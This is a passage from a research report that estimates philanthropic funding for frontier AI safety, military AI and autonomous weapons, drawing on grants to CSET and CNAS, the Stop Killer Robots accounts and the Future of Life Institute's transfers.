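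Immigration research clearly falls outside all three areas. Chip research is harder to classify. The most capable AI systems need huge numbers of advanced chips, so a government that controls the chips has some control over who can build such systems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence and security think tank, makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*. Some of CSET's recent work fits the argument too, such as a September 2026 report, listed on CSET's *Compete*, that assesses methods of checking where exported AI chips are. But most of the earlier chip research was about American competitiveness and secure supplies, so it is a weak candidate for frontier AI safety and belongs at most in a high count.

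CSET also does a smaller amount of work on AI safety itself. In 2021 it began a series of introductory papers called *Key Concepts in AI Safety* and published a report on AI accidents, with hypothetical scenarios and policy suggestions. It held a workshop with Google DeepMind in July 2023 on the risks of frontier AI, and another in 2025 on AI systems that automate AI research. CSET's annual report (2023) also describes Foundational Research Grants, a programme that pays outside researchers for technical work such as making sure that general-purpose AI systems operate as intended. As with other regranting, this money could be counted twice.

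A CSET reading guide, last updated in December 2023, sorts the centre's most-read and most important work by subject, which allows a rough estimate of the proportions. It has 35 items, excluding translations, general explainers and posts on President Biden's AI order.

| Subject | Items | Share | Same share of $101.92M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI harms and risks | 4 | 11% | $11.6M |
| Military AI (the Replicator series) | 4 | 11% | $11.6M |
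| Chips | 7 | 20% | $20.4M |
| Talent and education | 4 | 11% | $11.6M |
| Biotechnology, cybersecurity, China and data | 16 | 46% | $46.6M |

By this measure, more than half of the money went to subjects outside the three areas, even if all of the chip research counts as frontier AI safety. The measure is crude because CSET chose the items itself, and a blog post counts as much as a database that took years to build. Counting research teams instead gives a somewhat larger military share. Applications was one of five lines of research in 2023, or 20 percent, and one of seven teams in 2025, or 14 percent. A range of 11 to 20 percent seems reasonable for the military share, or $11.6 million to $20.4 million over the life of the grants. Part of that money might belong to autonomous weapons, because Replicator's drones would qualify if they can choose their own targets.

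A few months of output is too small a sample to show how much of CSET's work concerns military AI. Four reports from May and June 2025 on its *Reports* page cover open science, the job market for AI ethics, an AI initiative in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and competition among AI companies. None is mainly about military AI, though the Applications team was busy with its work on Chinese contracts that year. The website's subject pages are also unreliable, since the February 2026 report on the Chinese army's requests appears on the Compete page, next to the work on chips.

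### Three rules for classifying a grant

A researcher can classify a grant by the funder's label, by the recipient's mission or by the project's output.

The label rule puts the whole grant wherever the funder filed it. It is quick, and two people who apply it will nearly always get the same answer. But funders can label the same kind of work differently. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity. In October 2024 Hewlett gave CSET another $275,000, and the grant description mentions military uses, cybersecurity, biotechnology and the future of work, but not risks from advanced AI. Hewlett and Open Philanthropy may have paid for the same report, yet the label rule puts their money in different areas.

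The mission rule assigns the whole grant to the area the recipient exists to work on. This works well for a single-issue campaign but poorly for CSET. Its mission, according to CSET's *Funding Policy*, is to provide decision-makers with data-driven analysis, and policymakers' questions partly determine what it studies. Someone who had to choose one of the three areas would probably choose other military AI, since the centre's subject is security, but would probably choose "none of these" if that were an option.

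The output rule divides the grant according to what the project produces. It takes the most effort to apply, and the result depends on whether the researcher counts reports, staff or spending. It also comes closest to measuring how much work a problem is getting, which is what a donor wants to know.

The CNAS grant shows that the rules can classify even a simple project very differently. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $101,187 over 18 months for a working group on the risks of military AI. Experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe were to study confidence-building measures, which are steps that states take to avoid miscalculation and war. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under risks from advanced AI, and CNAS's mission, national security, is far broader than any of the three areas. Only the output rule classifies the grant as military AI, even though the project is almost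 entirely about that subject.

A grant from the Future of Life Institute is a more mixed case. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) announced $1.5 million for an 18-month project on what AI means for nuclear weapons, biosecurity, military autonomy and cybersecurity. The project was to include expert workshops, fellowships, research and a 2026 summit in Washington. In the announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, warns of "devastating misuse and accidents" as AI grows more powerful, so his organisation would probably label the grant as AI safety. The federation, which scientists founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, now works on many kinds of science policy.

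Nobody has published a budget for the project's four subjects. If each received a quarter of the money, $375,000 for military autonomy would count as autonomous weapons funding, and $375,000 for the nuclear work would count as other military AI. The remaining $750,000, for biosecurity and cybersecurity, would count as frontier AI safety as long as that work concerned how advanced AI could help attackers.

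| Grant | Label rule | Mission rule | Output rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, $101.92M | Frontier AI safety | Other military AI, or none | 11–20% military AI, 11–31% frontier AI safety, the rest neither |
| CNAS, $101,187 | Frontier AI safety | None | Other military AI |
| Federation of American Scientists, $1.5M | Probably frontier AI safety | None | A quarter autonomous weapons, a quarter other military AI, half frontier AI safety |

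The 31 percent for CSET includes all of its chip research.

The output rule gives the most sensible result for all three recipients. For a grant with a specific purpose, such as the one for the CNAS working group, a one-sentence description is usually enough to apply the rule. General support takes more work, which is only worthwhile for large grants. CSET received about a thousand times as much as the CNAS working group, so an error of one percentage point in CSET's military share matters about ten times as much as leaving out the working group.

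Coefficient Giving still funds mixed projects of this kind. One is the CNAS project behind the argument about chips. Its five lines of work cover the safety of US military AI, how China's leaders think about AI and stability, the dangers of advanced AI, the control of chips, and trade policy.

### Low and high counts

The published breakdown of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants gives a low and a high count for each cause. Its compiler looked at the websites of all 89 organisations the fund recommended that year and assigned each one to one or two causes. The low count for a cause includes only organisations he was confident worked mainly or entirely on it. The high count adds the full grant of every organisation that had the cause as one of its two. His best guess is the average of the two counts.

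| Cause | Low count | High count | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.17M | $30.62M | 1.09 |
| Biosecurity | $2.25M | $2.88M | 1.28 |
| Various | $1.32M | $2.89M | 2.19 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03M | $0.29M | 9.73 |

The fund gave $34.23 million by this count, so AI's share was between 82 and 89 percent. The low counts add up to $31.78 million, which leaves $2.46 million in doubt. The low and high counts for AI differ by the same amount, so every organisation with two causes had AI as one of them. The high counts add up to $36.69 million, more than the fund gave, because each doubtful dollar appears in two rows.

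The effect of the same $2.46 million varies widely from row to row. It adds only 9 percent to AI's low count, because most of the fund's money goes to organisations that do little besides AI work. For other catastrophic risks, $262,000 in doubtful grants makes the high count almost ten times the low one. The average of the two is not much help there, because it is more than five times the low count and only about half the high one.

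Military AI resembles that last row. Much of the work takes place inside general security institutes, so few grants are clearly for military AI and those are small, but the ones that might count can be very large. For the CSET, CNAS and federation grants, a strict low count for other military AI includes only the CNAS working group, at $101,187. The high count includes all three recipients and comes to $103.5 million, more than a thousand times as much. Without CSET, the high count is $1.6 million, about 16 times the low one.

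Output shares give a far more useful range than a high count that treats research on student visas as military AI. If 11 to 20 percent of CSET's money and a quarter to a half of the federation's went to other military AI, the total for the three is between about $12 million and $21 million. The upper figure counts the federation's cybersecurity work as military. Nearly all of the total comes from CSET, so the range is only as reliable as the rough count of CSET's reports and teams.

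### Checking whether two coders agree

One person compiled the Survival and Flourishing Fund's breakdown and classified all 89 organisations in it. His low and high counts reflect his own doubts, but not the possibility that someone else would have sorted the organisations differently. The usual check is for two people to classify the same grants separately and compare their answers.

The table below uses nine real grants, but the coders' answers are invented. Two of the grants went to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition* lists $67,000 to plan projects on AI accidents in the context of technological competition. Its *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability* lists $365,361 for work on hypothetical scenarios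 about AI and strategic stability, though the wiki marks that entry as having failed its source check. Suppose coder A follows the funder's label for CSET, coder B considers CSET a military think tank, and both interpret the other grants the same way.

| Grant | Amount | Coder A | Coder B | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, January 2019 | $55.00M | Frontier | Military | No |
| CSET, January 2021 | $8.00M | Frontier | Military | No |
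| CSET, August 2021 | $38.92M | Frontier | Military | No |
| CNAS working group | $0.10M | Military | Military | Yes |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1.50M | Frontier | Frontier | Yes |
| CISAC, strategic stability | $0.37M | Military | Military | Yes |
| CISAC, accident risk | $0.07M | Frontier | Frontier | Yes |
| Hewlett to CSET, cybersecurity | $2.00M | Neither | Neither | Yes |
| Hewlett to CSET, general support | $0.28M | Military | Military | Yes |

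They agree on six grants out of nine, or 67 percent. Some of that could be luck, because two people who chose at random would also agree now and then. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each category. Coder A chose "frontier" for five of the nine grants and coder B for two, so by chance both would choose it 5/9 × 2/9 = 12.3 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 3/9 × 6/9 = 22.2 percent for "military" and 1/9 × 1/9 = 1.2 percent for "neither". Chance agreement is the sum, 35.8 percent. Kappa is then (0.667 − 0.358) ÷ (1 − 0.358) = 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers often describe a value of this size as moderate.

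Agreement is even lower when measured by money. The six grants on which the coders agree are worth $4.3 million out of $106.2 million, or 4 percent. Coder A assigns about 140 times as much money to frontier AI safety as to other military AI, while Coder B assigns about 65 times as much to other military AI as to frontier AI safety. A study of funding should therefore report agreement by value as well as by number of grants.

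The three disagreements are all the same disagreement about CSET, and more careful reading would not resolve it. The coders need to write a rule for classifying general support to security institutes, then test it on grants that neither has seen. The test would need many more than nine grants, because with only nine, one changed answer can move kappa by more than 0.1.

High agreement between coders would not prove that the rule was good. If both coders copied the funder's label, they would agree about every CSET grant from Open Philanthropy and put $101.92 million into frontier AI safety, including the money for research on chip factories and visas. Publishing each coder's answers next to the grant descriptions lets readers see which rule produced a total and recalculate it under another.

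## Autonomous weapons: the accounts of the Stop Killer Robots campaign

CSET's main funder publishes its grants, but it is hard to decide what the money was for. The purpose of Stop Killer Robots' funding is clear, but most of it comes from anonymous donors through a Swiss foundation, so a search of grant databases finds very little of it.

The alternative is to start from what the campaign spent. Subtracting any government money gives roughly the amount of private money its work used. A researcher can then add what member organisations spend on the subject from their own funds, leaving out anything the campaign passed on to them. Spending and giving can differ in any one year, because a charity can save money and use it later, but over several years the two should be close.

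According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, the coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries at the end of that year, about three times as many as at the end of 2018. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. A small staff briefs diplomats, tracks each country's position and helps members lobby their own governments. The steering committee's nine members include Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Article 36, a British group that specialises in weapons law.

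### The 2025 accounts

The annual report includes a statement by the accounting firm RSM. The table below groups five small lines for UN meetings, advocacy trips and outreach.

| Line | Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Donations | 720,939 |
| Grants received | 477,813 |
| Sales | 475 |
| **Total income** | **1,199,228** |
| Media and communications | 110,662 |
| Staff | 105,738 |
| National programme support | 68,351 |
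| Research and monitoring | 52,877 |
| Other operating costs | 41,912 |
| Financial costs | 39,360 |
| International action | 37,488 |
| UN meetings, advocacy trips and outreach | 25,035 |
| **Total expenses** | **481,423** |
| Net financial income | 16,958 |
| **Surplus** | **734,763** |

The grants of CHF 477,813 are money the campaign received, not money it gave to members. The statement does not list the donors behind either of the two large income lines or define the difference between a grant and a donation. Payments to members probably fall under national programme support, but the statement includes no separate figure for them.

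The accounts cover only five months, so a surplus of 61 percent of income is less unusual than it would be for a full year. The campaign set up a Swiss association in 2023, but the association had no money or staff through 2024 and began operating in August 2025. Until then, Mines Action Canada, a coalition member that works mainly on landmines, held the campaign's money.

Expenses averaged about CHF 96,000 a month, or CHF 1.16 million over a full year. Scaling up income in the same way gives CHF 2.88 million, which is almost certainly too high, because donors often pay in large instalments and a new association needs money to start with. The surplus would cover seven to eight months of spending at the 2025 rate, so much of the income was probably meant for 2026.

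Even the spending figure may be too low. In its *Annual Report 2024*, Stop Killer Robots expected the association to run independently only from the first quarter of 2026, so Mines Action Canada could still have been paying some bills in late 2025. Staff costs of about CHF 21,000 a month also look low for Geneva. The campaign had eight staff in 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2021* (2024). Some salaries may be recorded under communications and research, or in the Canadian accounts.

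### Earlier years in the Canadian accounts

Mines Action Canada was the fiscal sponsor of Stop Killer Robots, so its accounts include the campaign's money. The financial summary in Mines Action Canada's *Biennial Report April 2023* lists the campaign's spending on a single line, as $1,961,894 in the year to March 2024 and $1,834,096 in the year to March 2025. That was about three-quarters of the charity's total spending. A researcher who excluded Mines Action Canada's accounts as those of a landmine organisation would miss almost all of the campaign's money.

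The summary does not include a currency, but the totals are probably in Canadian dollars. At average exchange rates of about 74 and 72 US cents per Canadian dollar, they come to US$1.45 million and US$1.32 million. If the figures were already in US dollars, both totals would be more than a third higher.

Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022) has a full financial statement for two earlier years. The amounts appear to be in US dollars, because the grant lines nearly match a total that the campaign gives in that currency. The campaign spent $1,320,190 in the year to March 2020 and $1,117,869 in the year to March 2021. Spending fell because governments cancelled talks during the pandemic, which cut spending on international and regional meetings from $314,485 to $21,680. Spending on staff and on support for members rose.

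| Period | Spending | Small grants to members |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 – March 2020 | $1.32M | $413,527 |
| April 2020 – March 2021 | $1.12M | $425,100 |
| April 2021 – March 2022 | $1.1M–$1.5M (estimate) | $417,000 |
| April 2022 – March 2023 | $1.1M–$1.5M (estimate) | $309,200 |
| April 2023 – March 2024 | $1.45M | $224,900 |
| April 2024 – March 2025 | $1.32M | $232,280 |
| April – July 2025 | $0.44M (estimate) | – |
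| August – December 2025 | $0.60M | – |

All amounts are in US dollars, with the Swiss figure converted at $1.25 to the franc. The estimates for 2021 to 2023 assume that spending stayed within the range of the years on either side. The estimate for April to July 2025, which falls between the Canadian and Swiss accounts, assumes the campaign kept spending at its previous monthly rate.

If the same assumption holds for January to March, spending in calendar year 2025 was about $1.37 million. Nearly a third of that is the estimate for the four missing months. A range of $1.2 million to $1.6 million allows for errors in that estimate and for bills that Mines Action Canada may have paid after July.

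The series adds up to roughly $9 million over almost seven years, less than a tenth of what CSET received from its main funder. The campaign spent about as much in 2025 as it had before the pandemic, but philanthropic giving to frontier AI safety at least doubled between 2024 and 2025.

Income is less reliable than spending for the year of the move to Geneva, because the campaign's reserves may have moved too. In the year to March 2025, Mines Action Canada reported a surplus of C$261,823, yet its net assets fell by C$201,919. About C$464,000 therefore left its net assets without appearing as spending. The summary gives no reason for this, and it may be an accounting correction. But the campaign had been putting its annual surpluses into a restricted reserve, and Mines Action Canada's restricted reserves fell by more than half that year. If the money later reached the Swiss association, part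 of the association's 2025 income came from gifts that donors had made years earlier. Adding up income from both sets of accounts would count those gifts twice.

### Who the donors are

The first institutional gifts to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots were small. Its *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) lists $25,000 from the Network for Social Change in the 2015 financial year and $25,000 from the Oak Foundation in 2017. Several anonymous individuals then began giving through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva, and the campaign was able to raise its whole 2019 budget of 1.2 million dollars or francs (then worth about the same). It hired its first two staff members and a consultant between June 2018 and January 2019.

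The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots later described these donors as an anonymous group based in Geneva. They give to the Swiss foundation, which until 2025 passed the money to Mines Action Canada. The charity therefore recorded a gift from a foundation, whose name is public, although the money came from individuals. The foundation is outside the United States, so probably no American tax return lists the payments.

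Human Rights Watch is the fiscal sponsor of the campaign's charitable giving programme in the United States, which probably raises very little. Online and workplace donations came to $670 in the year to March 2021. All income other than foundation money and interest came to about $26,000 that year, or 2 percent of the total. Foundations provided 97 percent, and 99 percent the year before. Identifying the American programme's donors would therefore reveal little about who funds the campaign.

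Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) names one other donor, United Peace International, a private Japanese funder that paid for outreach and advocacy. The campaign named it again the following year, but gave no amount either time. The Swiss Philanthropy Foundation still supplied most of the money in 2025.

Government support seems to have been very small. Austria was the first government to contribute, giving €6,500 in September 2018. The statement for the year to March 2020 shows $7,100 from government, about half a percent of income. This may be the same Austrian money recorded late. The following year's statement shows no government income.

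The Swiss statement for 2025 does not list government funding separately, but the Canadian accounts for the previous two years give indirect evidence of who funded the campaign. Over those two years, Mines Action Canada received C$4.01 million from foundations and spent C$3.80 million on the campaign. It received another C$1.42 million, mostly in grants, and spent C$1.34 million on its other work. These close matches suggest that foundation money paid for the campaign and the other income paid for the other work. If so, nearly all of the campaign's spending in those years was philanthropic, and the same is probably true of 2025.

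The campaign still depends on very few people, possibly fewer than support the frontier AI safety organisations that rely on Coefficient Giving. The priority for 2025 in the 2024 report was to find more donors and secure multi-year funding. It isn't possible to check whether any of the Geneva group also give to AI safety or appear in another survey under their own names.

### Small grants to members

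The campaign has made small grants to its members since 2018. In the year to March 2025 it gave them $232,280 in two rounds, for national work in 26 countries and for regional and thematic projects. A Finnish group published a research paper on a possible arms race in autonomous weapons. A Pakistani organisation made videos of young people explaining why they supported the campaign.

The campaign regrants this money to members, so its own spending already includes it. The amount to subtract from members' spending to avoid double counting used to be larger. Small grants fell from 38 percent of the campaign's spending in the year to March 2021 to about 18 percent in the year to March 2025. In dollars, they fell by 45 percent from $425,100, even though total spending rose. The steepest drop came after March 2022. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* (2024) gives a total of $309,200 in small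 grants for the year to March 2023, and they fell again the following year, by more than a quarter.

Part of the reason may be that the campaign now does more work itself. It created a research and monitoring team at the end of 2021, which by March 2025 was tracking the positions of all 193 UN member states. The coalition has also kept growing, so less grant money has to serve more organisations. That year's grants would have been worth about $850 each if divided equally among the 274 members the coalition had in March 2025, but most members got nothing. Some probably do little work on autonomous weapons in a year without a grant.

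### What the members spend themselves

The campaign's accounts leave out the time that Human Rights Watch, PAX, Article 36 and others have spent on autonomous weapons at their own expense since the campaign began. Until 2018 the campaign had no dedicated staff, and Human Rights Watch employed the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham. Any total for those years based only on the campaign's accounts is therefore too low.

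Mines Action Canada is the easiest member to estimate because its summary separates the campaign from its other work. The other work cost C$668,697 in the year to March 2025. More than half of that went on youth programmes, which mostly dealt with landmines, cluster munitions and bombing in populated areas. A few activities concerned autonomous weapons, including a University of Ottawa engineering course and trips to a conference in Vienna and to the UN General Assembly. If these took a tenth of the money, they cost about US$48,000. The tenth is a guess, but doubling it would add less than US$50,000.

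The estimate for the three better-known members is almost entirely guesswork. Their output shows that they do substantial work on the subject, but not how much that work costs. In 2020 Human Rights Watch published a survey of 97 countries' positions and, two months later, a second report. It published another in 2025 with a Harvard law clinic. PAX collected 170 signatures from Dutch scientists and contributed to a European Parliament resolution. Article 36 coordinated the campaign's staff from March 2021 until January 2024.

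If each of the three has between half a post and two full posts on autonomous weapons, at $120,000 a post including overheads, each would spend $60,000 to $240,000 a year, or $180,000 to $720,000 together. The other five steering committee members, apart from Mines Action Canada, might spend $20,000 to $80,000 each, because several are small networks. Including Mines Action Canada, the nine organisations would spend between about $330,000 and $1.17 million a year.

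| Part of the estimate for 2025 | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | $1.2M | $1.6M | Accounts, with a four-month gap |
| Article 36, PAX and Human Rights Watch | $0.18M | $0.72M | Guess at staff numbers |
| Mines Action Canada's own work | $0.05M | $0.05M | Accounts and a guessed share |
| Five other steering committee members | $0.10M | $0.40M | Guess |
| 292 other members | $0 | $0.29M | Guess of up to $1,000 each |
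| Total | $1.5M | $3.1M | |

The last group could matter because it is so large. If the average were $5,000 rather than $1,000, the group would spend nearly as much as the campaign. That seems unlikely, since many members are small volunteer groups or focus mainly on other issues. The table also excludes organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute, that work on the subject with their own money but mainly for other reasons.

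The total could be too high because some of the members' money may come from governments, which have paid charities for public education and for monitoring earlier disarmament treaties, or from the campaign itself. For example, Article 36 may have received a fee for coordinating the staff, in which case both organisations' accounts for 2021 to 2024 would include the same money. Payroll records or timesheets from the three larger members would reduce the uncertainty more than further work on the campaign's accounts.

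A low estimate limited to documented spending should include only the campaign itself, at about $1.4 million a year, while its members' spending should be added in the high estimate.

### The wider mandate of 2025

The campaign widened its scope in 2025. Nicole van Rooijen, who started as executive director that January, writes in the annual report that it had previously worked only on autonomous weapons. It now also covers AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and, more broadly, "the automation of harm by armed actors". In her account, the treaty is still the main goal and the new subjects are a way to build pressure for it. The campaign also wants to examine what it calls the "pipeline of harm", which begins when someone collects personal data without consent and can end with an algorithm selecting a person as a target.

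The campaign now also works on targeting advice and decision support, which count as other military AI, so its spending is no longer all for autonomous weapons. Its donors, staff and main goal are largely the same. If a fifth of its annual $1.4 million went to the new subjects, $280,000 would move to other military AI, nearly three times the grant for the CNAS working group. Even with no change in donors' priorities, that shift would also raise the measured ratio of frontier AI safety funding to autonomous weapons funding by a quarter if the campaign were the only recipient in the autonomous weapons category.

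The proportion is unknown, because the 2025 accounts divide spending by activity, not by type of weapon. The published work suggests it was small in the first year. The campaign's Substack newsletter carried an interview that discussed Israel's reported use of two decision-support systems, Lavender and Habsora, in Gaza. Most of the other main activities in the annual report still concerned the treaty, including the UN meetings, the pledge for members of parliament and a statement for investors on autonomous weapons.

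Some of the campaign's work already went beyond autonomous weapons before 2025. In 2022 it began a series on "digital dehumanisation", which included interviews about facial recognition in cities, and its researchers published a report on automated decisions in civilian and military life. Some of this work fits neither autonomous weapons nor military AI. A researcher who applies the new mandate only from 2025 could therefore record a sudden fall in spending on autonomous weapons that partly reflects the change in mission statement.

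How much of the campaign's money should move from autonomous weapons to other military AI depends on whether it is classified by mission or by output. All of it can stay under autonomous weapons if it is classified by mission, since the new mission statement still puts the treaty first. Some should move if it is classified by output, and a reasonable range for 2025 is between nothing and a fifth. The disputed $280,000 is dual-purpose spending, so it should count only toward the high estimates for autonomous weapons and other military AI.

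## The Future of Life Institute, which funds both causes

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the same treaty as Stop Killer Robots, makes grants for frontier AI safety and lobbies for AI laws in Europe and the United States. It files its accounts in the German parliament's public register of lobbyists, but they are easy to misread because money moves between the institute and organisations run by some of the same people. Mostly because of these transfers, its reported grants fell by more than 97 percent in 2023 and its reported income rose ninefold over the next two years.

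### One weapons grant in 2015

In January 2015 the institute published an open letter calling for research to avoid dangerous developments in AI, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research. The letter's priorities included autonomous weapons and how people could keep control of them, according to Article 36, the British group on the campaign's steering committee.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* lists a $136,918 grant to Heather Roff of the University of Denver. Several governments had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without settling what it meant, and Roff's project was to define it. The project would also build a free dataset of semi-autonomous weapons, and Article 36 would take the results to diplomats.

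Roff received $136,918 of Musk's $10 million gift, or 1.4 percent. Her share of the first round of grants was higher if the institute kept some of the money for later. For example, if that round gave out $7 million, she received 2.0 percent of it.

A researcher working only from the institute's tax returns would miss most of the 2015 commitment. *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in ProPublica's database of charity returns, shows only $2.1 million in contributions for 2015. The institute spent $9.4 million in total from 2015 to 2018. Musk therefore probably paid in instalments, or some of the money reached researchers without passing through the institute's books.

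### The accounts for 2022 to 2025

The 2022 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, the 2023 and 2024 figures from its *Audited Financial Statements*, and the 2025 figures from its *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Grants | Other programmes | Management | Income | Donations from unrelated donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $372.7M | $5.1M | $1.2M | $4.4M | $0.02M |
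| 2023 | $9.2M | $6.1M | $1.0M | $5.1M | $0.62M |
| 2024 | $7.3M | $8.6M | $1.6M | $21.3M | $0.09M |
| 2025 | $26.7M | $17.6M | $1.9M | $45.4M | $0.04M |

Income here means donations, dividends and interest, before gains and losses on investments. The last column subtracts gifts from the Lightcone Foundation, a related organisation, which provided $45.2 million in 2025. (It is separate from Lightcone Commons.)

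The two sets of accounts that include 2023 give different figures for that year's grants, $9.86 million in the earlier set and $9.20 million in the later one. The difference is $657,759, and the later set lists $657,760 for "contracts and awards" under other programmes. The institute evidently moved this spending out of grants, since its total spending for the year changed by only about $3,000 between the two sets.

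The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) gives a third figure for grantmaking, $9.94 million, which is $80,000 more than the higher of the other two. The following year's figures are easier to reconcile. The *2024 Annual Report* gives $8.45 million for grantmaking, which is the sum of the $7.26 million in grants and $1.19 million in contracts and awards in the accounts. The narrower definition, which counts only grants, is better for comparing years because contracts and awards are not gifts to other charities.

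### Who received the $372.7 million

The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) does not mention grants on this scale. It reports total spending of $4.4 million and lists five grants totaling $3.7 million, the largest for conserving biodiversity.

Tax returns explain about half of the total. Kindora, a website for fundraisers, reproduces the grant lists from those returns on its page *Future of Life Institute*. The page shows $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25,025,000 to establish the Future of Life Foundation, both of which the return describes as related organisations. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but the recipients' own returns show that they received the money in 2022. Siviq, another site that republishes tax data, has Lightcone's first return, which shows the same amount from related organisations. Cause IQ shows $25,025,000 in contributions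 to the Future of Life Foundation in 2022.

Lightcone's board members in 2022 were Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom also sat on the institute's board. That year Lightcone spent nothing on staff and made only one grant, $10 million to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at another charity from which the donor recommends later gifts. Lightcone still held $147.7 million at the end of the year.

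The two transfers add up to $187.6 million, which leaves $185.1 million unaccounted for. Kindora lists another $19.5 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, but even if the institute had paid all of them in 2022, more than $165 million would remain. The five grants in the annual report are far too small to account for the rest. Another transfer to a related organisation seems the most likely explanation, since an outside charity would probably have announced a gift that large, but no public record confirms it.

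Another database, Impala, seems to leave out gifts of securities. Its *Future of Life Institute* shows only $56.5 million going to Lightcone. Lightcone's return values the securities in the original transfer at $112.6 million, which leaves $50.0 million in cash. Adding a later grant of $6.5 million gives Impala's figure.

### How one gift became several

Nearly all of this money comes from a very large donation that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made to the institute in 2021. The institute received $670.5 million in contributions that year. According to Intellispect, $665.9 million of that was not in cash. The institute lost $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021, and its investments lost another $150.8 million in 2022, so a good part of the gift's original value never became available for grants.

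Lightcone then began sending money back to the institute. Kindora lists gifts of $4.25 million and $21.05 million. These amounts match the investments the institute received as donations in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 accounts show another $45.2 million.

| Transfer | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All donors to the institute | 2021 | $670.5M |
| Institute to Lightcone | 2022 | $162.6M |
| Institute to Future of Life Foundation | 2022 | $25.0M |
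| Lightcone to institute | 2023 | $4.3M |
| Lightcone to institute | 2024 | $21.1M |
| Lightcone to institute | 2025 | $45.2M |

The rows add up to about $929 million, but donors gave only $670.5 million. The rise in the institute's income after 2023 is also misleading. From 2022 to 2025, it raised less than $0.8 million from everyone other than Lightcone. Its annual reports are consistent with this, listing income of about $625,000 for 2023 and $85,000 for 2024.

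Counting Lightcone's gifts as new money would overstate the growth in AI safety funding. So would using Kindora's dates, which put $207.1 million of the institute's grants in 2025, nearly eight times the figure in the accounts. Using the $372.7 million would overstate growth even more, because it is more than three times Stephen McAleese's total for all AI safety funders in 2024.

The solution is to count money only when it leaves the institute or pays for the institute's own work. By that measure, spending has grown. Spending on the institute's own programmes more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, and marketing and communications alone rose from $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025.

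Donor-advised funds make this rule harder to apply. The institute gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2021 for work supporting its own mission, and Lightcone gave $10 million the next year. The money counts as a grant when it enters the fund, but it may not reach anyone working on AI until years later. The tax return of the charity that holds the account also doesn't link payments to the donors who recommended them.

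Smaller sums also pass between the institute and other funders in the surveys. Open Philanthropy gave it $626,000 in general support from 2017 to 2020. Open Philanthropy says one $100,000 grant was mainly for running a call for research proposals on AI risk, so some of that money may have supported the same research as the institute's own grants. In the other direction, the institute gave $161,865 to the Good Ventures Foundation for an AI fellowship programme. It also took part in a 2024 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose totals may include some of the same grants.

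### How much of the 2025 grants stayed in the group

The 2025 accounts do not show how much of the $26.7 million in grants went to related organisations. Their note on related parties lists seven nonprofits whose boards include the executive director, among them Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation and the biodiversity charity Wise Ancestors. The note covers money received from Lightcone, shared costs, and pay and fees to board members, but lists no grants to related organisations. American accounting rules require charities to disclose such grants when they are material, so the amount was probably small. The 2025 tax return should show the amount, but ProPublica's series ends with 2024.

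The share has been high before. The $6.5 million grant to Lightcone does not appear in Lightcone's 2022 income, so the institute probably made it in 2023 or 2024. 2024 is unlikely because the institute's grants that year totaled $7.3 million, and its annual report lists $1.5 million of that as going to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. If the institute made the Lightcone grant in 2023, Lightcone received 71 percent of that year's grant money and sent $4.25 million back in the same year.

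That would leave $2.7 million for everyone else in 2023, yet that year's annual report lists 16 outside grants worth $8.6 million. Later payment could explain some of the difference. For example, the institute announced $1.5 million for the Federation of American Scientists in 2024, but its returns through that year show only half of that amount. Other grants on the list may have come from the donor-advised funds. Either way, the grant list and the accounts cover partly different money, so adding them together would be a mistake.

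### Looking for the weapons work

The Future of Life Institute's accounts, annual reports and *Finances* web page do not divide spending by issue. The accounts separate grants, other programmes and management, then break each down into costs such as payroll and travel. The annual reports separate grantmaking, policy, and education and outreach. *Finances* gives percentages for personnel, media and events. A trip to a conference on autonomous weapons could fall under policy or travel, as could a trip to a summit on frontier AI.

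The public grant list is the most obvious substitute, but it contains very little about weapons. None of the 16 descriptions on the 2023 list mentions autonomous weapons. The closest is a $252,000 grant to the Oxford China Policy Lab, which studies risks from competition between the United States and China, particularly in AI. About half of the money on the 2023 list, $4.3 million, went to five organisations that do or support technical AI safety research, such as FAR AI and the Alignment Research Center.

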